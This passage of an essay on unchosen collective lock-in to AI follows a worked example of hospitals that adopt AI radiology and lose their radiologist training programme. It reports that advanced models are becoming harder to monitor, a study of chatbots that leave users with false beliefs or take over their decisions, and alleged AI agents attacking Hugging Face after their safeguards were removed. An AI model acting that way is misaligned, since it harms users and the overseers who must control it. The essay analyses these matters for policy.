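Now suppose that for 2, paid at the start, the hospital can keep an exit open, perhaps by keeping some doctors in practice. If things go badly, it leaves and avoids the whole loss. Adoption is then worth

0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5

At a price of 2, the exit is a good purchase even though the hospital has a 70% chance of never needing it, because it prevents an average loss of 6. Nobody really knows such probabilities for a new technology, but a rough estimate is enough here, since the exit is worth buying at that price if the chance of the loss is above 10%.

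A slow exit is worth less. If the hospital has already suffered half the loss by the time it gets out, adoption with the exit is worth only 2. The result also depends on who bears the loss. If the loss of 20 falls on patients, the hospital itself gains an average of 7 without the exit and 5 with it. A manager who looks only at the hospital's accounts will cancel the exit, although patients and hospital together are better off with it.

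For the exit to help, the hospital must also notice in time that things are going badly. The loss the exit prevents, on average, is 6 multiplied by the chance of noticing in time. At a price of 2, the exit is worth buying only if that chance is above one in three.

### Oversight without an exit, and an exit without oversight

*Oversight* is people's ability to see what an AI system does, judge it, and correct or stop it. A region can have oversight and still be unable to give up AI. Suppose ten experienced radiologists remain, and every day they check a sample of the AI's readings, look for patterns in its errors, and overrule it where it is wrong. They oversee the system well, but they couldn't read every scan in the region themselves.

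A hospital can also keep its reliance on AI reversible without overseeing the AI. It might keep all its radiologists for emergencies but never ask them to check the AI's work. It could go back to using doctors tomorrow, but nobody would know if the AI was making enough mistakes to justify the switch.

Oversight requires that somebody can switch the system off when it goes wrong, while reversibility requires that the hospital can go on treating patients while the system stays off.

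Oversight can weaken even if a hospital changes nothing. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. Developers also keep replacing their models, so a hospital has to check each new version. This came up in the Pentagon case, when Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch" for Claude. According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". The same is true of the companies that replaced Anthropic. Any customer must either keep an old version and fall behind, or accept new ones and keep checking them.

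Changing vendors can also remove a check on how people use AI. Anthropic's terms set an outside limit on what the military could do with Claude. The Pentagon argued that the uses in question were already prohibited, in which case the limit added little. But Judge Henderson, dissenting from the appeals court's decision, warned that Anthropic's presumed replacement would have to agree to the government's demands or risk the same designation. A customer who can leave easily has more power over a vendor, which is welcome when the vendor overcharges but more worrying when it refuses a use it considers dangerous.

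### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that makes both oversight and exit harder. While a technology is new, people can change its course easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing course is slow and expensive. In his example, an early British royal commission thought the motor car's worst problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Nobody at the time could have predicted the car's other harms with enough confidence to act on them.

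The region's hospitals follow this pattern. When three of them have adopted AI, twelve more can do so without harming the training programme, so protecting it requires no sacrifice, but nobody has much reason to think about it. After the programme closes, everyone can see the problem, and 25 hospitals have to change course together. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and arrangements that people can easily correct when they turn out to be mistaken, rather than trying harder to predict, because predictions about new technologies are so often wrong.

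The dilemma is more severe in some cases than in others. Some of the missing knowledge is available early to anyone who looks for it. The programme's director could have said at any time that it needed 25 hospitals. Late control can also succeed when there is a good substitute. Rich countries stopped making most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer within about a decade of agreeing to act in 1987, although refrigerators and air conditioners everywhere used them. They could keep using refrigerators because they switched to other chemicals, much as the Pentagon kept using AI by switching models. Collingridge's warning is most serious where the only substitute for a technology is a skill that people are losing.

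### When lock-in is welcome

People can't easily stop using sewers and electricity, and hardly anyone wants the option. A city that kept cesspits working as a backup to its sewers would waste money and spread disease. If AI reads scans better and more cheaply than doctors do, keeping doctors ready to replace it may look just as pointless.

This objection is partly right. Hospitals have backup generators in case the grid fails, but they don't plan to treat patients indefinitely without electricity. Similarly, a second AI system from an unrelated developer might be a better fallback than a reserve of doctors, provided the two systems don't share a cloud supplier or make the same mistakes.

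But everyone notices a power cut, whereas a missed tumour may go unnoticed for years unless somebody has the skill to look for it. People also have more than a century of experience with electricity. Welcoming a technology doesn't mean welcoming every version of it. People in many old cities are glad to have sewers but regret that theirs carry rainwater and sewage in the same pipe, because combined sewers overflow in heavy rain and are very expensive to replace.

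Maintaining an alternative to AI can lead to deaths as well as expense. Suppose AI finds 95 of every 100 cancers and doctors working alone find 90. If a hospital has doctors read a fifth of its scans without AI to maintain their skills, it misses one more of every hundred cancers. The hospital can avoid most of this harm by having the doctor read each of those scans first and the AI check it afterwards. Doctors still get their practice, and the main drawback is the extra time it takes them.

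The training programme can still be too expensive. Keeping it costs the hospitals $12.5 million a year, which is worthwhile on average only if the chance of losing $40 million a year is above about 31%. If AI became so reliable that the region estimated the chance at 10%, closing the programme would seem sensible.

But Arrow and Fisher's argument applies here too, because closing the programme is the step that is hard to undo. If closure proves to be a mistake, and the annual loss shrinks steadily from $40 million to nothing over the fourteen years it takes to rebuild the profession, the total loss is about $280 million. Keeping the programme open for one more year costs $12.5 million, so waiting is worthwhile if that year has more than about a 5% chance of preventing such a mistake. A region that expects to learn a lot about its AI in the next year should therefore probably wait, even if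 it expects to close the programme eventually.

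## When an outcome counts as chosen by nobody

Nobody in the example region set out to close the radiologists' training programme, so the closure was unchosen in the sense of being unintended. "Unchosen" has at least four other meanings. An outcome may be unforeseen or unforeseeable, it may lack the consent of the people it affects, or it may be undecided, meaning that no institution with the power to decide the matter ever did. Who is responsible depends on which of these meanings apply.

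### Five meanings of "unchosen"

The closure was *unintended*, because no hospital, developer or official aimed at it. This means they didn't plot against patients, but they can still be to blame for the closure. Suppose a hospital knows it will be the sixteenth to stop hiring trainees, and stops anyway to save money. It doesn't want the programme to close, but it accepts the closure as a side effect. People are often to blame for side effects they knowingly accept. For example, a driver who speeds to get home is to blame for endangering pedestrians, even though the driver only wants to get home sooner.

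An outcome is *unforeseen* if nobody thought of it in time. The programme's director knew how many hospitals it needed, but the first hospitals to adopt AI did not. Their ignorance excuses them unless they should have asked. A hospital that had sent trainees to the programme for thirty years should have called the director before stopping, so its ignorance is a poor excuse.

An outcome is *unforeseeable* if nobody could have predicted it with reasonable effort. If the programme had closed because its three best teachers happened to resign in the same month, no telephone call would have revealed the danger, and it would be unfair to blame the hospitals. In the original example a call would have revealed it, although the director could not have said how many hospitals would buy AI or how soon. (Courts have their own tests of foreseeability.)

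The patients did not consent, though they bear the whole loss. Better foresight would not have changed this, since hospitals can predict a loss exactly and still impose it on people who never agreed to it. Agreeing to each step is also different from agreeing to the result. Every patient in the region might sign a form accepting that AI will read their scan, without any of them accepting a shortage of radiologists. If the complaint is about consent, the hospitals owe patients a justification, even if the hospitals are not to blame. If the patients had voted for lower health charges, knowing that this would lead to the shortage, they would share the responsibility.

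Finally, the closure may have been *undecided*. Suppose the region has a health ministry with enough money and authority to keep hospitals hiring. When 27 hospitals are still hiring, an official sends the minister a warning memo, and the minister reads it and does nothing. The closure is still unintended, and patients still have not consented to it, but the minister could have acted and is responsible for letting it happen. If no memo arrives because writing it is nobody's job, the fault lies in how the ministry is organised. If the region has no ministry, we have to ask who should have created one.

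*Unchosen collective lock-in* is lock-in that results from many separate decisions, none of which was a decision to bring it about. An outcome can fit this definition even if somebody foresaw it and could have stopped it.

### Losing influence a little at a time

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest argument that humanity as a whole could lose its influence in this way, without any AI system seizing power and without anyone deciding to give it up. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the scenario as unintentional and involving many agents, with no single defining event. The argument has six steps:

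1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without human work and thought.
2. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
3. What these systems produce may then drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
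5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one makes the others worse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more.
6. If all the systems drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, perhaps not even enough to keep themselves alive, and they cannot undo the change.

Much of the argument depends on the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need them. This is plausible, since a government that relies on taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. Political scientists have long argued that governments living on oil revenue can be less responsive to their citizens, though they dispute how strong the effect is. The claim that people would also lose their deliberate influence is less certain, because people without jobs can still vote.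 The argument holds only if votes count for less once the state no longer depends on voters for anything else.

Kulveit and colleagues explain why organisations would keep adopting AI even if they disliked the result. Those that hold back lose business to those that don't. People also stop investing in human skills when they expect AI to overtake them. In the hospitals' region, a medical student who expects AI to read all scans within ten years will probably choose another speciality. The programme could run out of applicants while thirty hospitals still wanted to hire its graduates. The region would then lose its radiologists because people expected AI to be good enough, even if it never was.

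Nobody would have intended or decided on the process, but it is no longer unforeseen, because Kulveit and colleagues published their warning in January 2025. A government that has read it cannot later say that nobody had thought of the danger, though a small hospital still could, because it can't work out from a warning about civilisation how many trainees its region needs.

### Would people let it happen?

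Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. In the two scenarios Jedlička examines most closely, one by Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback makes the danger worse. Real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the weavers were.

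Jedlička also expects different outcomes in different countries, rather than a single worldwide slide into powerlessness, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently. If the prediction of powerlessness alarms enough people, they could even prevent it from coming true.

This is a fair criticism of any scenario that presents the outcome as nearly inevitable, but the historical examples are not very reassuring. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted them. Kulveit and colleagues expect states with AI-enhanced security forces to be able to contain a revolt.

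Resistance also needs a grievance that people can see. Weavers could see the looms that were replacing them. When a hospital stops hiring trainees, nobody loses a job, and patients whose tumours were missed may never find out. Jedlička's objection is therefore stronger against scenarios of mass unemployment than against the unnoticed loss of a skill.

If societies can resist becoming dependent on AI, those that stay passive are failing to do something they could do, so they have less claim to say that nobody chose the result. Jedlička also thinks that people whose livelihoods depend on AI could form a political bloc to defend it, in which case some people would be choosing dependence for everyone else as well as themselves.

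### Do users choose it?

Someone who asks a chatbot what to do seems to be choosing freely. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude models classify the conversations, and they checked the classifications against human ratings on a separate set of conversations.

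Researchers looked for conversations in which an AI might leave users with false beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. Severe cases were rare. The most common severe risk, false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

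The users had usually asked for what they got, such as verdicts on their partners and word-for-word messages to send, and they seldom objected to the answers. Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs up more often than average.

Users rated conversations well below average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, presumably because they had not noticed anything wrong.

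So users do choose, at least at the time, though some would take the choice back if they knew more. We can't tell how many from the study, because it examined conversations one by one, usually without data on what people did next, and people who rate conversations may not be typical. Many users may also have had good reasons to ask for advice and been right to take it.

Even if every user chooses freely, none of them chooses the combined effect. Developers use people's ratings to train their models. If users reward answers that make decisions for them, later models may encourage everyone to defer more, although nobody asked for that. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this mechanism with a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, picking the answers it scored highest barely changed the share of such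 answers. The study therefore did not confirm that ratings lead to greater deference, though they might. But it did give Anthropic evidence from its own users that people can approve of conversations that may weaken their judgment, and because the study is public, other developers have that evidence too.

### A wrong or a misfortune?

If nobody behaved badly and a region still ended up unable to do without AI, this would raise what the philosopher David Estlund (2020), in *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, calls the *culprit problem*: "How can something be wrong without any culprits?" One can find culprits after all, explain how there can be a wrong without them, or admit that the situation is bad but wrongs nobody. The choice matters to the victims because resentment and indignation are fitting responses to a wrong, but not to bad luck such as stubbing a toe on a stone.

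Estlund tests the idea of a wrong without culprits by imagining that a hurricane produced the same situation. In the hospitals' region, the equivalent would be a disease that killed most of the programme's teachers. The programme would have closed, and patients would have suffered the same harm. They would have had reason to grieve and to ask for help, but nobody to resent. So if the actual closure wronged them, the explanation must include something about how people brought it about.

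Estlund suspects that culprits are easier to find than many writers assume. People can be to blame for what they failed to do, for carelessness, and for acts whose effects appear after they have retired or died. In the region, the culprits might include a developer that could tell from its orders that the programme was in danger and kept quiet, or a government that abolished the regional planning board twenty years earlier. A failure to repair the closure would be an additional wrong, and would not explain why the closure itself was wrong. Estlund does not rule out wrongs without culprits, but leaves those who believe in them with a lot to explain.

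The philosopher Jonathan Wolff is more willing to accept that some harms are not injustices, and distinguishes structural harm from structural injustice in a chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown, 2024). When millions of people start shopping online, many shops lose money, but it is debatable whether anyone has treated the shopkeepers unjustly. Wolff argues that a structural injustice requires a social structure, something that keeps it in place, serious harm, or a risk of it, to some group, and a reason to regard that harm as unjust. The reason might be that the group was already disadvantaged, that people had reasonably planned their lives around the old arrangement, or that the harm falls on them disproportionately.

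The closure has the first three features. The annual saving keeps each hospital from hiring again, and patients suffer the errors. Whether it is unjust depends on facts that the example leaves out. If rich patients can travel to a region that still has enough radiologists and poor patients can't, Wolff's first reason applies. Trainees who had moved to join the programme could complain that the closure upset their plans. If everyone bears the loss equally and nobody had relied on the programme, the closure may be only a structural harm. Wolff thinks society still has strong reason to remedy such a harm, so a health ministry can act without first settling whether the closure is unjust.

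Others say the wrong is *domination*. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose account Estlund discusses, holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices and the other has no control over that power. Before the programme closes, a hospital will go back to employing doctors if a developer raises its price by more than $0.5 million a year. Once there are too few doctors to hire, only competition from the other developer restrains the price, and little restrains it if that company leaves the market. On Pettit's view, the remaining developer then dominates the hospital even if it never raises the price, because the hospital depends on its goodwill.

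This explains why people might object to lock-in even when the AI works well and costs little. Estlund replies that a hurricane could produce domination too. If a storm destroyed a town's police force, strong residents could rob weak ones without fear of punishment, but the mere possibility of robbery would not mean that anyone had wronged the weak. That seems right about how power arises, but the developer, unlike the storm, can limit its power, for instance by agreeing to a price cap. If it refuses, a hospital may reasonably resent the refusal, and the developer is then to blame for something it did. Domination also leaves out part of the harm. If the forty hospitals had written the software themselves, no supplier would dominate them, but patients would be no better off.

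### Who could have stopped it?

The political theorist Maeve McKeown thinks writers on structural injustice pay too little attention to power. McKeown divides structural injustice into three kinds. It is *pure* if nobody intended it or could have foreseen it, and no agent can remedy it. It is *avoidable* if people could foresee it and some agents could remedy it but don't. It is *deliberate* if powerful agents keep it going because they benefit from it. McKeown argues that powerful agents bear moral responsibility for avoidable and deliberate injustice, and doubts whether pure cases exist. Even climate change, which McKeown considers a possible pure case, is due in large part to companies and states that could have done more.

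McKeown's example of avoidable injustice is the lack of affordable housing in the United States. Perhaps nobody intends people to become homeless, but the results are well known and governments have remedies. One programme in the South Bronx gave tenants legal aid between 2005 and 2008 and prevented eviction in 86% of cases. The example of deliberate injustice is sweatshop labour, which McKeown says clothing multinationals perpetuate by lobbying and by writing lax standards for themselves. Other people's actions sometimes thwart their plans, but McKeown points out that an attempt to preserve an injustice can be blameworthy even when it fails.

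Little lock-in to AI looks pure by this standard. Collingridge's warning dates from 1980, and by the end of 2025 governments could also read *Gradual Disempowerment* and the Polish colonoscopy study. A health ministry may not know which training programme will close or when, but it knows enough to count the hospitals still hiring. If it can also pay some of them to keep hiring, the closure is avoidable, and on McKeown's view the ministry is morally responsible for any injustice that results.

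Deliberate lock-in is harder to establish. Suppliers profit from switching costs, but they don't necessarily act to preserve them. A supplier is locking customers in deliberately if it makes data difficult to export so that they will stay, but not if they stay because their staff have got used to the product. The two can look the same from outside. Klotz noticed established software vendors adding AI features, for example, but we would need to know why the companies designed them that way to tell which explanation applies.

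Suppliers' motives also matter more for some kinds of lock-in than for others. Suppliers control data formats, contracts and prices, so they have much more power over whether a hospital can change vendors than over whether a region trains doctors. A developer may gain when hospitals have no doctors to go back to, even if it did nothing to cause this, and its worst fault may be that it saw the danger and gave no warning. The ministry may be unable to make one company's software work with another's, but it can fund a training programme.

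A case can also change from one kind to another. Jude Browne, who edited the book with McKeown, would reserve the term "structural injustice" for outcomes that nobody can trace to particular agents, and is interested in how such an injustice can become one with identifiable faults. In the region, this could happen when the director's warning reaches a minister with the power to act on it.

McKeown's three kinds don't cover every case. Suppose the region has no ministry, and the director warns all forty hospitals that the programme is about to close. The closure is now foreseeable, so it isn't pure. But no hospital can prevent it alone, so it isn't avoidable in McKeown's sense either, and nobody is bringing it about on purpose. The forty hospitals could save the programme together, but they have no organisation through which to do it. Their responsibility then depends on whether they had a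 duty to create one.

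## Responsibility as liability: cause, fault and damages

When something goes wrong, most people ask who caused it and whether that person was at fault. Courts do much the same before they order anyone to pay. Iris Marion Young called this the *liability model* and thought it unsuited to harms that arise when many people follow accepted rules. It is still worth testing, because where it works, victims get money from a particular party rather than a general promise to do better.

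### Five conditions and four parties

On this model, liability has five conditions. Four of them (cause, knowledge, voluntariness and fault) are much the same as the conditions for blame. The fifth is agency, the ability to act for reasons. The table applies them to the closure of the region's training programme. The hospital in the table is the tenth to adopt AI, and the doctor is a radiologist there.

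| Condition | Developer | Tenth hospital | Regulator | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cause | Yes, by selling | Yes, by not hiring | Yes, by approving | Hardly |
| Knowledge | Perhaps, from its orders | Only if it asked the director | Only if it looked beyond the product | Perhaps, from the lack of trainees |
| Voluntariness | Yes | Yes, at a cost | Perhaps not | Hardly, since managers decide |
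| Fault | Not unless it hid something | Not by current standards | Not if it did its legal task | No |

The radiologist contributed little to the closure, although a senior doctor who recommended ending the traineeships would have contributed more. The hospital could have gone without its $0.5 million a year. That would have been a real sacrifice, but the hospital wasn't forced to act unless it would otherwise have had to close a ward. The regulator may have had no choice, because if the law requires it to approve any scan reader that is safe and accurate, an official who refused approval to protect a training programme would have broken the law.

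Nobody clearly meets the last condition. Standards of care come largely from what competent people in the same trade do, so a practice becomes harder to fault as it spreads. In medicine, hospitals that don't use AI may even come to fall below the standard. If AI finds more cancers than doctors working alone, a patient whose cancer a doctor missed might sue the hospital for not using AI. But nobody is likely to win a case against the hospital for failing to hire a trainee. If a hospital asks its lawyers only how to avoid being sued, they will probably tell it to adopt AI.

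### Many hands, or a machine nobody controls?

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article about public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson still argued for judging each official by their personal contribution. Ibo van de Poel and colleagues later defined the problem more strictly, as one that arises when a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. The forty hospitals do not clearly meet this definition, because they have no joint board or budget and have never acted as a group. If a group must be organised to be responsible, the hospitals are not responsible for the closure even as a group.

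The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, the *responsibility gap*, in 2004. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises his argument, manufacturers are normally responsible for defects in their products, but a machine that learns may act in ways its maker can neither foresee nor control. Society must then either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for what they do. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that an autonomous system may have no human operator to hold responsible, and that its maker may be a loose group of programmers who know little about how people use it.

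The region's difficulty comes from the number of separate decisions and has little to do with the machine's autonomy, as two changes to the example show. Suppose first that radiologists overseas, rather than an AI, read the scans over the internet for the same price. No machine decides anything, yet the hospitals still stop hiring trainees and the programme closes. Now suppose that the AI reads the scans, but one company owns all forty hospitals. The AI is just as unpredictable, but if the programme closes, a single board has closed it, and patients know whom to ask about it. The board might well close it, since the company saves $20 million and patients bear the $40 million, but it couldn't claim not to know how many hospitals were still hiring.

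An AI's autonomy could matter more once a society depends on it. If the AI misses tumours for reasons that nobody can reconstruct, there may be a responsibility gap for those errors, and few doctors would be left to notice them. Philosophers disagree about how serious such gaps are. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts fatalists, who think nobody can close the gap, with deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with it. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, is close to the deflationists. Hilbert argues that every machine-learning system starts from an objective that people chose, so a chain of human decisions leads to every output. On this view, the chain would break only if a system could replace its own objectives with ones that did not depend on anyone's earlier choices.

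Describing machines as autonomous can also hide the people behind them. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) objects to the phrase "went rogue" because it draws attention away from the many people who produced a model's training data, ranked its answers, wrote its guiding principles and set the thresholds for its safeguards.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the responsibility gap consists of four gaps. People may be unable to find anyone to blame, people involved may be unable to explain their conduct to those it affects, officials may be unable to explain theirs to the public, and those who build and use AI may be unaware of their duties to prevent harm, or unable or unwilling to fulfil them. The region has the last of these, which can arise without an autonomous machine. Its hospitals can explain why they stopped hiring, but none thought it had a duty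 to find out what would happen to the programme.

### Would a different rule help?

Lawyers have several ways of making someone pay when the ordinary rules don't. One is a well-known negligence test proposed in 1947 by the American judge Learned Hand, under which a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. For a hospital, the precaution is to keep hiring, which costs $0.5 million a year, and the harm is $40 million. A hospital that stops hiring is negligent if there is more than a 1.25% chance that its decision determines whether the programme survives.

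The hospital's decision determines whether the programme closes only if exactly fifteen of the other hospitals stop. If each of the other 39 independently has a 40% chance of stopping, the probability of this is about 13%, and the hospital is clearly negligent. If each has a 90% chance, the probability is practically zero, and the hospital is not negligent. So every hospital passes the test just when the programme is almost certain to close. Even when a hospital fails the test, patients would have to persuade a court that it owed them a duty to keep hiring.

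*Strict liability* makes a party pay whether or not it was at fault. Courts have long applied it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, and many countries apply a version to defective products. Suppose a law required whichever hospital brought the number hiring below 25 to pay the whole $40 million a year. No hospital would accept that bill to save $0.5 million, so adoption would stay at fifteen, which is the best result for the region. But the sixteenth hospital would face ruin for a decision that the first fifteen made free of charge. Hospitals would also rush to be among those fifteen, and if three of them stopped hiring in the same week, a court could hardly tell which one had caused the damage.

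Dividing the damages among manufacturers avoids this. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered a claim about DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriage. It later caused cancer in some of the daughters of women who took it. Decades later, the daughters often couldn't tell which company had made their mothers' pills. The court allowed them to recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market.

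If the hospitals that had stopped hiring split the $40 million loss equally, each would pay $1 million a year to save $0.5 million if all forty adopted. If sixteen adopted, each would pay $2.5 million. Fifteen hospitals could adopt safely, and no other would want to join them. The incentive works as long as the loss is greater than the adopters' combined savings and the hospitals know about the rule before they decide.

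Legally, though, market-share liability doesn't fit the region's case, because it addresses missing proof of which defendant caused the harm. The manufacturers had sold a harmful drug, and the daughters lacked only proof of who had sold it to whom. Everybody in the region knows which hospitals stopped hiring, but no rule prohibited it. A legislature could create one, but it would then be charging hospitals for abandoning training, and it would be simpler to do that openly with a fee.

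In an October 2026 article in *PNAS*, Hilbert proposes grading responsibility by layers of intention: choosing what a system should optimise, training it, deploying it, instructing it and monitoring it. For each layer, Hilbert argues, courts should ask whether the party's conduct was intentional and under what description, whether it foreseeably caused the harm, and what share of the harm is attributable to it. Someone who makes a die with the same number on every face intends that number, while the maker of an ordinary die intends only the range of possible results. The developer of a language model is like the maker of a die with an astronomical number of sides. Hilbert holds the developer responsible for the kinds of harm it could expect from its design, even though it chose none of the model's words.

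This is useful when a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide, but much less so for the closure, which is not an output of any AI system. The forty hospitals all belong to the deployment layer, and all intended to read scans more cheaply. Grading their intentions gives each an equal share but does not establish whether they owe anything.

Hilbert concedes that liability is hard to divide along a supply chain, and suggests borrowing from schemes that already deal with uncertain causes. In the United States, a tax on each vaccine dose pays for a compensation fund, and about 60% of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. If the region's hospitals read 4 million scans a year, a levy of $10 a scan would cover the patients' whole loss. A levy of about $3 would raise the $12.5 million needed to keep 25 hospitals hiring,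 which would prevent the loss. The levy seems to me the most promising of these repairs, though it works because it assigns no fault.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new rules on defective products will apply to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software and AI systems as products and their developers as manufacturers. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. If that proof is excessively difficult, a court may accept proof that a defect, or its causal role, is likely, according to EUbusiness.

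The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property they use exclusively for work or for data they use professionally. Economic loss alone is not enough for a claim.

A patient in the region could therefore claim against the developer if a defect caused the AI to miss their tumour, but not if an overworked doctor missed it after the programme closed, since no defective product was involved. A hospital that has to pay more because it can no longer do without AI has no claim under the directive either, since its loss is economic and it isn't an individual. National laws on negligence and contract still apply, with their existing limits.

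The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove by requiring companies to disclose evidence and by letting courts presume some facts unless the company disproved them. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and formally withdrew it that October (Burnat and Davidson, 2026, *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*). The directive might have helped patients with individual injuries, but it would have done little about the closure, where the evidence is clear but there is no legal duty.

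In the United States, some plaintiffs are asking courts to stop AI development rather than award damages for it. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices. They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, a harm to the health or comfort of the public at large (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*).

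The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' leaders to show that the companies knew of the danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. The complaint also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, damages are a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay more than it has.

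A court order avoids the problem of pricing a harm and dividing it among thousands of contributors. But this suit concerns catastrophes such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A freeze on new models wouldn't reduce the region's dependence, because its hospitals would go on using the systems they already have.

Companies that agree to hold back also run a legal risk. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a September 2026 case that accuses four developers of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown. Hospitals that agreed to limit how many of them would buy AI might face a similar claim, so fear of liability could discourage the cooperation that would have saved the programme.

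### Barriers and concealed risks

Liability works much better when one company knowingly did something that led to an identifiable harm. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* presents such a case against OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents running on the company's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI software, for about two and a half days. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing, used a flawed testing environment and misled the public about its precautions. A court has yet to decide whether these allegations are true. If they are, the case meets all five conditions, however autonomous the agents were.

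Courts have also begun to hold companies liable for products that people find hard to stop using. Hilbert describes a California case against Meta and Google in which the judge allowed claims about design choices, such as features that maximise the time people spend on social media. The jury found that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud" and awarded damages. That case concerned harm to an individual user, but a company can also design a product to keep organisations from leaving.

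Suppose one of the region's developers changes its file format, so that a hospital must pay $2 million to move its records when an ordinary export would cost $0.2 million. Internal emails show that the developer did this to stop customers leaving. The hospital can point to a decision, a motive and a loss of $1.8 million. It might sue for breach of contract or unfair competition, depending on what the developer promised and where it did business. Or suppose the developer's tests showed that doctors became worse at finding tumours after six months with its system, but its salespeople told hospitals that skills were unaffected. A hospital that gave up its training because of that assurance would have a good argument that the developer had misled it.

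Neither claim requires anyone to explain how the whole region became dependent, which makes both easier to win but limits what they achieve. The $1.8 million makes it easier for one hospital to change vendors, but it doesn't add any radiologists to the region. The claim about concealed risks could do more, especially if the threat of it made developers publish such findings while 25 hospitals were still hiring.

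### Who answers when something goes wrong

A right to hold someone responsible does little good if nobody responds. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports of harm involving AI. The database's editors had labelled 163 reports, concerning 48 incidents, as responses. Only five of these reports were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The others mostly recorded comments that companies gave when journalists or regulators asked, or reactions from victims, lawmakers and others.

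Knowing who was responsible didn't make a response more likely. One organisation had both built and deployed the AI in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Incidents in which the developer and deployer were both unknown, most of them involving deepfakes, made up 9% of the total and 29% of those with a response. The responses to deepfakes came largely from families, schools and legislators demanding action, so they are evidence of public anger more than of anyone being held to account. The numbers are also small, and the database depends on what English-language media choose to report.

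A system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made many more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson replied that customers had been able to adjust it. Developers can often point to a deployer's ability to adjust a system, while deployers can usually say that they relied on the developer. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that harmed organisations get better responses than harmed individuals. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but it opened an investigation within a month in a later case where the victim was an organisation.

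The closure of a training programme would probably never enter such a database, because no single event would give a journalist a story about AI doing harm. If organisations do have more power than individuals to get answers, patients depend partly on their hospitals to hold developers to account. That is a problem if the hospitals can't risk a dispute with those developers.

### How lock-in weakens liability

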